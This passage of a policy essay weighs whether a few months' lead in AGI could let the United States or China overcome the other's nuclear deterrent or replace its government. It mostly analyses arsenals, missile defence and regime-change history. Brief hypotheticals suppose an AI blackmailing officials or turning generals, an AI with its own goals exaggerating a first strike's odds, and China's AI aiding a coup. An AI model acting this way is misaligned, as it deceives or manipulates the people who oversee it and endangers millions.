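Sytsma assumes AGI can replace human workers perfectly and leaves out accidents and loss of control. These assumptions favour the leader, which in reality might have to switch off a dangerous system and lose months. The study also covers only economic dominance. A country with a far larger economy could outspend its rival on weapons, but the rival would still have its nuclear forces and its government, and might have years to respond.

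### What six months would be worth

Whether a short lead could be decisive depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AGI makes research m times faster, a six-month lead over a rival that gets no speed-up is worth 6m months of work at the old pace.

For the lead to be worth 20 to 30 years, like the technological gap in the Gulf War, m would have to be between 40 and 60. If m is 2, the lead is worth one year. A year's advantage would still help an army, but armies with equipment a year apart are roughly equal.

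Nobody has a good measurement of m today, but the evidence suggests that it is far below 40. Three kinds of evidence bear on it:

- METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then.
- When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up. They were unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.
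- The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If AI had made research several times faster over that period, the line should have become steeper, unless the research also became much harder.

Faster programming also speeds up research by less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and those need chips. AGI could change this quickly, so current figures are a poor guide to what happens afterward. But anyone who expects m to reach 40 is predicting a break with the present trend.

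A six-month lead gives the leader a smaller advantage if the follower speeds up too, which it probably would, since its own AI would be nearly as good. If the leader's research goes m times faster than normal and the follower's goes f times faster, the follower finishes its AGI in 6/f months, and the leader's advantage is then 6m/f months of work at the old pace. With m at 10 and f at 4, that is 15 months, compared with five years if the follower had no speed-up. After that, the gap stops growing if both AGIs are equally good, but keeps growing if the leader's AI has improved itself in the meantime.

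Factories and testing reduce the value of the lead further. If AI cannot speed up a share s of the work needed to field a new weapon, the whole process goes only

1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

times faster. The table gives the value of a six-month lead, in years of progress at the old pace, when the follower gets no speed-up.

| Research speed-up | AI speeds up everything | 10% stays slow | 20% stays slow | 50% stays slow |
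|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 times | 25 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 200 times | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1 |

If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work 200-fold, the rate in *AI 2027*, but the other tenth stays at its normal pace, a six-month lead is worth less than five years of ordinary progress. For the lead to be worth 20 years, AI would have to speed up at least 97.5% of the work, including construction, test flights and training.

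Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker doesn't have to manufacture anything. Anthropic reports that access to Mythos Preview let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have searched for those bugs just as quickly. A lead of a few months could therefore be very valuable in cyberwarfare.

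## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

To overthrow its rival's government, the leading state would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, stop them in flight, or keep anyone from launching them. Better hacking would not be enough if the rival could still retaliate. AI may well make all three tasks easier. But the attacker has to succeed against nearly every weapon on the first attempt, and the defender has fairly cheap ways to make that harder. A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to let either country disarm the other, though it could badly frighten the one that is behind.

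### What a second strike does

During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in return if it attacked (Goldstein and Salib 2025, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*). This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, depends on how many weapons survive the first attack and reach their targets, so a small arsenal that is hard to find can deter a state with a much larger one.

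A small nuclear arsenal may be enough to deter a much stronger country. North Korea has a tiny economy and perhaps 60 warheads, compared with thousands for the United States, but invading it would be extremely dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger country usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each government bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A government that expects to be overthrown would accept a very high risk.

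Nobody knows exactly how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Most of China's newer long-range warheads probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A handful of them could kill millions of people, so an attacker who wanted to overthrow the Chinese government by force would need to keep the number that got through at or very near zero.

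### The American and Chinese arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, gives these estimates for January 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | Perhaps 34 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 400 | About 340 silos, many of them probably empty |
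| Launchers on trucks for long-range missiles | None | About 130 |
| Missile submarines | 14, with about 970 warheads on board | 6, with up to 72 missiles |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | About 20 |

China also has about 300 truck launchers for a shorter-range missile, the DF-26, with perhaps 100 nuclear warheads. Those missiles can reach Guam but not the American mainland, which leaves roughly 500 Chinese warheads on weapons that might threaten the mainland.

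The United States has more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, which a Chinese attacker would have to find in the open ocean. China relies mostly on land-based missiles, so an American attacker would have to target silos, trucks and tunnels.

The Chinese arsenal is also growing. In its December 2025 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also said that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the 320 silos it has been building in three desert fields. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this.

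Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider it impossible, even for a large nuclear power, to stop China from retaliating with at least some of its nuclear missiles, because the launchers can shelter in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles, which seems to leave it open to a surprise attack. They think an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, though, when China would have time to arm the missiles. Their assessment is based on the technology of 2026, and the argument that a lead in AI could be decisive is that AI would change that technology.

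### Finding submarines

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to reveal even the quietest submarines. China's are much easier to find than those. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of the current class were about a hundred times louder than the stealthiest Russian and American submarines. Western officials say that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track them. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four of the six at their base and the other two at a shipyard, so an attacker that day would not have needed to search the sea for them.

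In a crisis, China would probably send its submarines to a bastion, an area of sea close to home where its ships and aircraft can protect them. The attacker would then have to get past those ships and aircraft as well as find the submarines. From the Bohai Sea, near Beijing, the submarines' missiles can reach the northwestern United States. China is also developing a quieter class of submarine, reportedly with Russian help.

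American submarines are much harder to find. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. AI can pick out a faint sound from background noise, but only if the sound reaches a sensor. China would need sensors across a large part of the Pacific and Atlantic, and weapons close enough to destroy every submarine at about the same time. One American submarine carries roughly 80 to 100 warheads, so missing one would be a catastrophe for China.

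If AI did make the oceans transparent, the defender could move its submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships and submarines cannot follow. Fearon, who credits this idea to a colleague, also mentions hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed. Either would take years to set up, and the defender might not have that long.

### Finding trucks and destroying silos

The same improvements in sensors could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. Satellites and drones already produce more images than people can examine, and AI could compare them all to detect a launcher leaving its garage.

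But finding a truck once is not enough. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to watch every truck continuously and be able to redirect its weapons in flight, or have weapons waiting nearby.

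The defender can hide missile trucks in tunnels, send out decoys, and choose routes at random. Randomness helps against any opponent, because even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss it can't observe. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any possible computer. The defender doesn't need him to be right. An attacker could settle for a good approximate answer, but missing just 2% of China's 130 or so trucks would leave two or three missiles, some of which carry up to three warheads.

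Aschenbrenner also suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into China and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Drones that small cannot carry much explosive or battery power, and somebody would have to deliver them to guarded tunnels deep inside the country. They would also have to stay hidden until the attack began, since the discovery of even one might put China's whole arsenal on alert. This might be possible after decades of progress in robotics, but it is a poor basis for claims about what a six-month lead could achieve.

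Silos cannot move, so the attacker knows where they are. The silos in China's new fields are about three kilometres apart and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. It is unclear which silos contain missiles, so the attacker would probably have to destroy the empty ones too. China will have about 370 silos once it finishes current construction. Aiming two warheads at each would use more than half of the roughly 1,370 warheads the United States keeps on its missiles.

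China could also launch before the attack arrived. According to the Pentagon report, China's satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That could leave China more than 20 minutes to decide whether to launch, though missiles from a nearby submarine would arrive sooner. Chinese troops practised something similar in a 2021 exercise. Commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the battalion launched its missiles on the spot instead of trying to escape.

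### Shooting missiles down

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported intercepting 99% of about 300 missiles and drones.

A 99 per cent interception rate would not be good enough against nuclear weapons, because three of every 300 warheads would get through and could destroy three cities. Many of the Iranian weapons were also slow drones. A long-range missile's warhead is harder to intercept because it arrives at several kilometres a second and can travel among decoys.

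Still, missile defence becomes much more useful after a successful first strike. If only six Chinese warheads survived, the United States would have to stop six instead of several hundred. It could also fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of a hit and they fail independently, four of them have a 94% chance of stopping the warhead. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the others.

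China already has ways around a missile shield. In July 2021 it tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world before releasing a glider that could change course. Such a weapon can approach from an unexpected direction with little warning. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into harbours on underwater drones. He notes that Russia developed a nuclear-armed torpedo partly out of concern about American missile defence.

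These alternatives undermine the claim that a shield would end deterrence, but they are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. The defender would also have to put such weapons in place before the shield was complete. A large shield would be visible for years if it were built by ordinary means, but perhaps only for months if robots built it.

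### Hacking the chain of command

Of the ways to overcome nuclear deterrence, hacking depends least on manufacturing. If an AI could break into the networks that carry launch orders, it might prevent retaliation without having to locate any submarines. China's highly centralised command could make this easier, because its missile bases need a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi controls the armed forces. An attacker who cut off the Commission might prevent every base from launching at once.

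The standard defence against hacking is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear forces already use air gaps to a significant degree, and Fearon thinks governments would use them more rigorously if AI became better at hacking. He also suggests backing up electronic codes with random codes printed on paper. Hackers have sometimes got malicious software into isolated systems on memory sticks. The best-known case is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. But Stuxnet damaged only part of one plant, while a disarming attack would have to stop every system that could launch a weapon.

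A successful hack would probably also be temporary. The defender could restore communications or send orders by another route, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or seize the government before that happened. The attacker would also struggle to know in advance whether the hack would work, because testing it on the real system could reveal it.

China could make an attack on its central command much less useful by authorising local commanders to launch if they lost contact with Beijing. But the Party would have to trust officers with nuclear weapons, which it has always been reluctant to do. Xi has removed many leaders of the missile force in recent purges, so he seems unlikely to give their successors more freedom.

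AI could become a weak point if governments use it to run their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already supports many nuclear command systems, probably in tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a person who decides based on an AI's warning still depends on the AI, especially if they have only a few minutes to check the warning.

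### Defeat without a shot

A government might also fall without any attack on its weapons. An AI might blackmail officials, turn generals against their leader or persuade millions of citizents to protest. Nuclear weapons are little use against this, because the government may not know who is responsible, and bombing a foreign city would not stop a coup in its own capital. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese Communist Party falls in roughly this way, and China's own AI helps the plotters.

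Fearon takes subversion more seriously than a disarming strike. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups spread distrust and weaken governments. He doesn't rebut the possibility that an AI could extort or control the people who run a nuclear arsenal, and says only that such an AI would cause even bigger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence. That is true, but he thereby concedes that sufficiently powerful subversion could defeat a nuclear state.

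Persuading people is much easier than organising a change of government. Even if many people dislike their rulers, they may do nothing because each is afraid to act alone. Plotters would have to recruit people with weapons and keep the plan secret from the security services, which might have good AI too. A foreign AI would have to do this in China, where the Communist Party controls the media and watches its officials closely.

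China can respond with tighter censorship, closer surveillance of officers, and a ban on foreign AI in sensitive jobs. The United States is more open to foreign persuasion, but power there is spread among Congress, the courts, the states and the armed forces, so subverting a few leaders would not be enough to control the country. Either government could also threaten retaliation if it discovered a foreign plot, so the plotters would have to avoid detection, which would limit how quickly and widely they could act.

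### The odds against 600 warheads

Destroying all of an arsenal is much harder than destroying most of it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the defender has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and the attacker has the same chance p of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 600 × (1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is p⁶⁰⁰. The table also covers arsenals of 1,000 warheads, a number the Pentagon expects China to exceed by 2030, and 3,700, the size of the American stockpile.

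| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 600 | Chance that none of 600 survives | None of 1,000 | None of 3,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% | 90% | 69% |

An attacker that destroys 99% of an arsenal of 600 warheads will almost certainly suffer retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 600, it needs about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one. Missile defence helps a great deal. If the strike destroys 99% of the warheads and the defence stops 90% of the rest, each warhead has a 0.1% chance of getting through, and there is a 55% chance that none does.

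In reality the failures would be correlated. If a submarine sinks, all its warheads are lost, and a single flaw can affect hundreds of weapons. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not open properly. That flaw would have helped an attacker even if the attacker had not caused it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 600 warheads depend on one command network, and that the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling it permanently. On average six warheads still survive, as in the first row of the table, but there is now a 99% chance that none survives and a 1% chance that all 600 do. When warheads fail together, a perfect strike is far more likely, but a failed strike is far worse for the attacker. This makes hacking attractive to an attacker, and it is why the defender should avoid depending on any single system.

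Failures can also be linked in ways that hurt the attacker. Destroying the first few launchers warns the crews of the rest, who may launch at once. A type of decoy that fools the attacker's sensors in one valley will probably fool them in every valley. Suppose an AI calculates a 99.99% chance of destroying each warhead, but there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood how China hides its trucks. If it has, many warheads survive. The chance of a perfect strike therefore falls from 94% to about 75%, and the attacker's uncertainty about its plan matters much more than the accuracy of its weapons.

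The attacker also has no good way to measure these odds. Even if every trial succeeded, it would take about 3,000 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. And the attacker would learn little about Chinese crews, decoys and codes from trials on its own test ranges. It can test some parts of the plan in peacetime, such as by following submarines for months, but it cannot rehearse destroying everything at once against an enemy trying to fire back. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right.

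A president would have to decide without knowing whether the AI's estimate of the odds of success was accurate, though a superintelligence that had been right about everything else might be very persuasive. If the leading state did not fully trust its AI, it would have another reason to hold back, because an AI with its own goals might exaggerate those odds.

### Whether AGI changes the nuclear balance

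Fearon concludes that AGI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about what AI could do, not how to define it. He complains that people who can attribute any physically possible power to a future AI can always invent a threat that has no answer. He thinks even a country without AGI has many ways to keep a few of its weapons safe.

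Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI "probably" won't end nuclear deterrence, according to the title of their interview with 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. By contrast, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could endanger the deterrence that has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. A Lowy Institute article goes further and claims that the logic of mutual destruction would no longer hold after AGI, because the winner would gain an almost unlimited advantage. That claim assumes the advantage would be large enough to disarm a nuclear power, which is the point in dispute.

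Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other country left its forces as they were, but his case depends on that country changing them. He is right if the country sees the danger and has time to react. His argument is weaker if the country leading in AI moves fast or hides what it can do. China could put warheads on its missiles and send its missile trucks into the mountains within days or weeks, but other changes take years. It began work on its three silo fields in 2020, and by the Pentagon's count it had loaded only about a third of the silos by late 2025.

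The result depends on which country can change faster. If construction and testing are slow, a six-month lead in AI could be worth less than five years of ordinary progress. The United States has been more than five years ahead of China in quiet submarines for decades, yet it showed no sign of believing a first strike would work even in 2020, when the Pentagon thought China had only a little over 200 warheads. A lead worth 20 or 30 years would be much more dangerous, especially if the defender had no AGI of its own and didn't know how far behind it was.

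The other papers in the collection focus less on whether AGI could really disarm a rival. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that a state may attack if it expects to lose its deterrent. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who proposed the plan for withstanding a rival's AGI, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, even when they are wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, but governments that fear losing their deterrents have good reason to keep their progress secret.

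### A lead that frightens a rival

A country's lead in AI can frighten a rival long before it makes it possible to destroy the rival's nuclear arsenal. Suppose AI enabled the United States to destroy 90% of China's 600 or so warheads. About 60 would survive, and no sensible president would attack knowing that. But Chinese leaders would not know whether the United States could destroy 90% or 99.99%, and they might plan for the worst. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, likewise argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can change the risks countries take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

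The steps that would protect China's weapons would also make an accidental war more likely. Keeping missiles armed and ready to launch on warning would make a first strike against them harder, but officers would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. A hacker could no longer paralyse the whole force if local commanders were allowed to launch, but then one commander's mistake could start a war.

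The United States would see armed trucks leaving their garages and might not be able to tell whether China was protecting them or preparing to attack. It would have its best chance of destroying the trucks before they dispersed. Knowing this, Chinese leaders would have a reason to disperse them early in any crisis. Fearon thinks that a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes it more likely to succeed, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike.

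## Whether either government would try to replace the other, and whether it would work

A state that kept its lead and found a way past its rival's nuclear weapons would still have to decide what to do with the rival. Past behaviour suggests that both the United States and China would be more likely to disarm or contain the loser than to try to replace its system of government. The United States is more likely than China to try, because it has removed foreign leaders many times, most recently in 2026. An attempt might well remove the rival's leaders but fail to establish a lasting government in their place.

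### A year of supremacy

Supporters of the race seldom explain what the winner would do next. In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen challenged them to explain it in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He supposes that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China and shows it off. Xi realises he has badly miscalculated, declares a national emergency and starts a programme that will catch up within a year. Until then the United States has millions of AGIs and no rival. Gwern suggests four things it might do. The table's last column gives a judgement of how a real government would see each one.

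| Option | Effect on China | Would a government choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale | Delays them | Probably, within limits |
| Get the UN to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China | Might stop the projects, and would start a war | Very unlikely, since China has a veto in the Security Council |
| Share or license the AGI to buy China off | Gives China less reason to race | Possibly, as part of a wider deal |
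| Do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more | None | Very likely, because it requires no decision |

None of these would remove the Party from power. The most likely outcome is a mix of hacking and growth. Companies would sell the AGI, intelligence agencies would sabotage Chinese laboratories as far as the president allowed, and officials would tighten export controls. Gwern expects governments to prefer an easy stopgap to a bold plan. After a year China would have its own AGI, and the chance to overthrow the Party would have passed without anyone deciding against it.

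He also rejects the reply that the AGIs will think of something, because cleverer advisers are no help if people have already refused every plan that would work. But this assumes that people have thought of every such plan, and a superintelligence might find an easier or less bloody one, like the coup in *AI 2027*. The one-year deadline is also an assumption. If an intelligence explosion widened the US lead each month, the United States could wait until an overthrow looked safe.

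### The bomb from 1945 to 1949

The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The US government later declassified how many atomic weapons it had in those years.

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, wanted to attack without an ultimatum, and reportedly said that if others proposed bombing at five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock. Gwern thinks that bombing Moscow could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but that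 it "was never going to happen". He concludes that once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects, they should have asked what they would do with a monopoly.

President Truman did neither, partly because the United States was militarily weak. In 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry the weapon, and a large team needed about two days to assemble each bomb. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or break the leaders' hold on the population. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

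Truman also thought such a war was wrong. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended a general who had publicly offered to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases, and Truman told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His officials also didn't know how little time they had. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that overestimates its lead can easily wait too long to use it.

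Superintelligence would make trying to replace a rival government more tempting than the early atomic bomb did. The bomb could only destroy, so Truman had to choose between killing millions of people and leaving Stalin in power. A president could also use AI to spy, persuade, sabotage and police, which would give him many options in between. He might also want to stop the rival's AI project because he feared the rival would lose control of it, even if he had no quarrel with its government.

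China has about 600 warheads, whereas the Soviet Union had none until 1949. But the fourth step assumes that the leading state has already neutralized those warheads, which would leave China more vulnerable than the Soviet Union was under Stalin. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore fairly good evidence that American leaders will not kill millions of people to keep a temporary advantage, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if they thought they could remove a hostile government with few deaths and little risk.

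### American attempts to change governments

Truman's restraint did not extend to secret operations. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, according to a scholarly roundtable on the book (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable 13-3*). The early targets included Albania and Soviet Ukraine, where communist rule survived. The covert attempts replaced the leader 39% of the time. They worked best against weak democracies allied with the United States, rather than against its most dangerous opponents.

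The United States began removing foreign leaders before the Cold War. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes counted about 120 forced removals of leaders worldwide between 1816 and 2011. The United States carried out 35 of them, about 20 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

O'Rourke argues that Washington acted more for security than for ideology. In her theory, a state attempts regime change only if it has a chronic policy conflict with the target and there is a plausible domestic alternative to the target's rulers. China meets the first condition but not the second, because the Communist Party allows no organised opposition that could take over. The United States always has an opposition party ready to govern, but that party would govern under the same constitution, so helping it into office would not be an overthrow.

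Melissa Willard-Foster, who studied 133 cases of regime change, argues in *Three Lessons from the History of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* that strong states overthrow leaders who seem harder to coerce than to remove. These leaders are weak both militarily and at home, and they can't easily give in to foreign demands because they might lose power for it. An American lead in AI could make Xi militarily weak, but he would still be strong at home, so he could make large concessions and stay in power. That would make a bargain more attractive to both governments.

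The Trump administration has been unusually willing to attack foreign leaders. In October 2025 Trump confirmed that he had authorised CIA operations in Venezuela. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump said that the United States was "going to run the country" until a transition, as Chatham House's *US to ‘run’ Venezuela after Maduro captured, says Trump* (2026) records. On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*

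The American Conservative's *Regime Change Roll Call* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration next wanted regime change in Cuba, by the end of 2026. The Cuban government was still in power in November, when Trump said he wanted to "get Cuba done" before leaving office and would consider force (O'Connor, in *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?*). US spending is also weighted towards the military option. Fortune (2026) calculates that the United States spends 28 dollars on the Defense Department for each dollar it gives the State Department to prevent conflict.

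But the administration settled for much less than a new system of government. In Venezuela, Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over, kept much of the old political and security apparatus, and gave Washington sweeping control over some of the country's richest oil fields, according to *Trump’s Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* (Averre, 2026). An American official told a columnist, "Our version of regime change is behavior change" (*Forget Regime Change. How About Behavior Change?*, Ya Libnan, 2026). Under this approach, a defeated China would have to give up its frontier AI and perhaps its claim to Taiwan, but the Party would stay in charge. Venezuela, Iran and Cuba are all far weaker than China, and none has nuclear weapons. They show how this administration treats weak enemies, and China would become one if it lost its nuclear deterrent.

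Official statements are a poor guide to what Washington would do if it had the chance to overthrow China's government. In 2022 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 said that the United States would seek good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. A month later American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, though they did not impose democracy there.

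Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argue in their 2024 essay "No Substitute for Victory" that the United States should try to win its rivalry with China rather than try to manage it, as Blinken's colleagues had. Victory would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people felt inspired to look for a less repressive form of government. Pottinger and Gallagher welcome the idea of a China free of communist dictatorship, but they expect Chinese people to bring it about and do not propose an invasion. Their hope resembles Amodei's "eternal 1991". A president who shared it and had superintelligence could help the process along, and might find it hard to distinguish that help from overthrowing the government.

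### Chinese aims abroad

Chinese leaders have professed non-interference in other countries since 1954, when China and India included it in their Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. Mao violated this principle by supporting communist insurgents across Southeast Asia, including the Khmer Rouge, who went on to rule Cambodia. His successors largely ended this support. China's last major war was its 1979 invasion of Vietnam. It withdrew after about a month and left the Vietnamese government in place.

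Beijing behaves very differently in places it considers its own. It had promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, but it imposed a national security law there in 2020 and changed the election rules in 2021 so that only approved "patriots" could stand. It has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and the island's elected government would be unlikely to survive that. Beijing justifies both policies by claiming that the territory is Chinese, so they provide little evidence about its plans for the United States, as does most of the record that worries Aschenbrenner.

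China has mostly tried to influence policy in foreign democracies. American intelligence officials reported before the 2024 elections that China was not trying to decide the presidential race, but was working against some congressional candidates it saw as hostile, particularly over Taiwan. Trying to get friendlier members elected relies on Congress keeping its power.

Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that they supplied AI surveillance systems to 63 countries, while American companies supplied 32. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. These exports make it easier for other governments to become or remain authoritarian. But they strengthen whoever is already in power, so they are better evidence that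 China is willing to protect dictators than that it plans to create new ones.

Two scholars of Chinese foreign policy disagree about how far Beijing's ambitions go. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in "A World Safe for Autocracy?" (2019) that the Party is mainly trying to protect its rule at home. In her view, it wants a world in which nobody can isolate or undermine it for being authoritarian, but it has little wish to make other countries copy its system. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, uses Party documents in *The Long Game* (2021) to argue that China has pursued a strategy to displace American order since the end of the Cold War. He says China first tried to blunt American power, then began building its own power in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and has tried to expand worldwide since about 2016.

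If Weiss is right, a victorious Party would want the United States to stop threatening it. If Doshi is right, it would also want American alliances to end and other countries to follow Beijing's lead. Neither aim requires making the United States a one-party state. An America that had lost its allies, its best chips and its nuclear arsenal could still hold elections. So the dispute matters a great deal for Japan and Taiwan, but less for whether the American constitution would survive.

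The main reason to expect worse is that the winner would fear revenge. Document No. 9, an internal Party directive from 2013, listed Western constitutional democracy first among ideological dangers. A Party that had just disarmed the United States would worry that Americans would elect someone who promised to rearm. It could respond by monitoring American laboratories and factories, or by deciding who was allowed to govern. Superintelligence would make monitoring easier, but if the Party did not trust the monitoring, it might do both. An American president would face the same problem with a defeated Party, which would have strong reason to rebuild in secret.

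Neither country would probably try to replace the other's government. If the United States had already disarmed China, the chance that it would try to end the Party's rule seems to be about one in three. The chance that China, in the same position, would try to end constitutional government in the United States seems to be about one in six. Both figures are guesses, and they depend heavily on who is in office. They would be much lower for a state that still had to fear nuclear retaliation, and higher if the loser had broken an agreement or seemed close to building its own superintelligence.

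### Whose victory would be worse

The United States is more likely to attempt an overthrow, but that does not make it the worse winner. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion, accepts for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the government that built it, and asks why people in other countries should prefer an American one.

Those who do prefer it point first to courts, voters and a free press, which can stop a president from using AGI to take absolute power, or at least make it harder. Americans can also replace their government every four years, so a bad early decision about AGI need not be permanent. Others think the world would hear less about accidents in a Chinese project, as it heard too little about the start of the Covid pandemic. Several mention that China has fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence, and some share Aschenbrenner's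 worry about the Party's record.

The sceptics answer that American laboratories also publish little about their work, and that talk of a Manhattan Project for AI sounds to foreigners like a call for global domination. One sceptic expects American billionaires to keep the gains from AGI and trusts the Chinese Communist Party more to share them. Another participant replies that Xi has campaigned against inequality but strongly opposes "welfarism", and has been reluctant to give consumers money even in a weak economy.

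The American elections of November 2026 are a useful test of the claim about voters. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance blamed their party's losses partly on the war with Iran, as O'Connor reports. Voters thus punished a president for attacking a foreign government, which could not happen in China. But the vote came eight months after the war began, and an overthrow that used superintelligence might be over before anyone could vote on it. Trump was also talking about force against Cuba again within days of the election.

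The Party might conceivably become milder if its power were secure, since it represses people largely because it fears losing power. But dictators have rarely relaxed for this reason, and their subjects would have no remedy if they did not. The better argument for preferring an American victory is Aschenbrenner's point that democracies can correct their mistakes. That argument holds only while elections and courts can still restrain whoever controls the AI.

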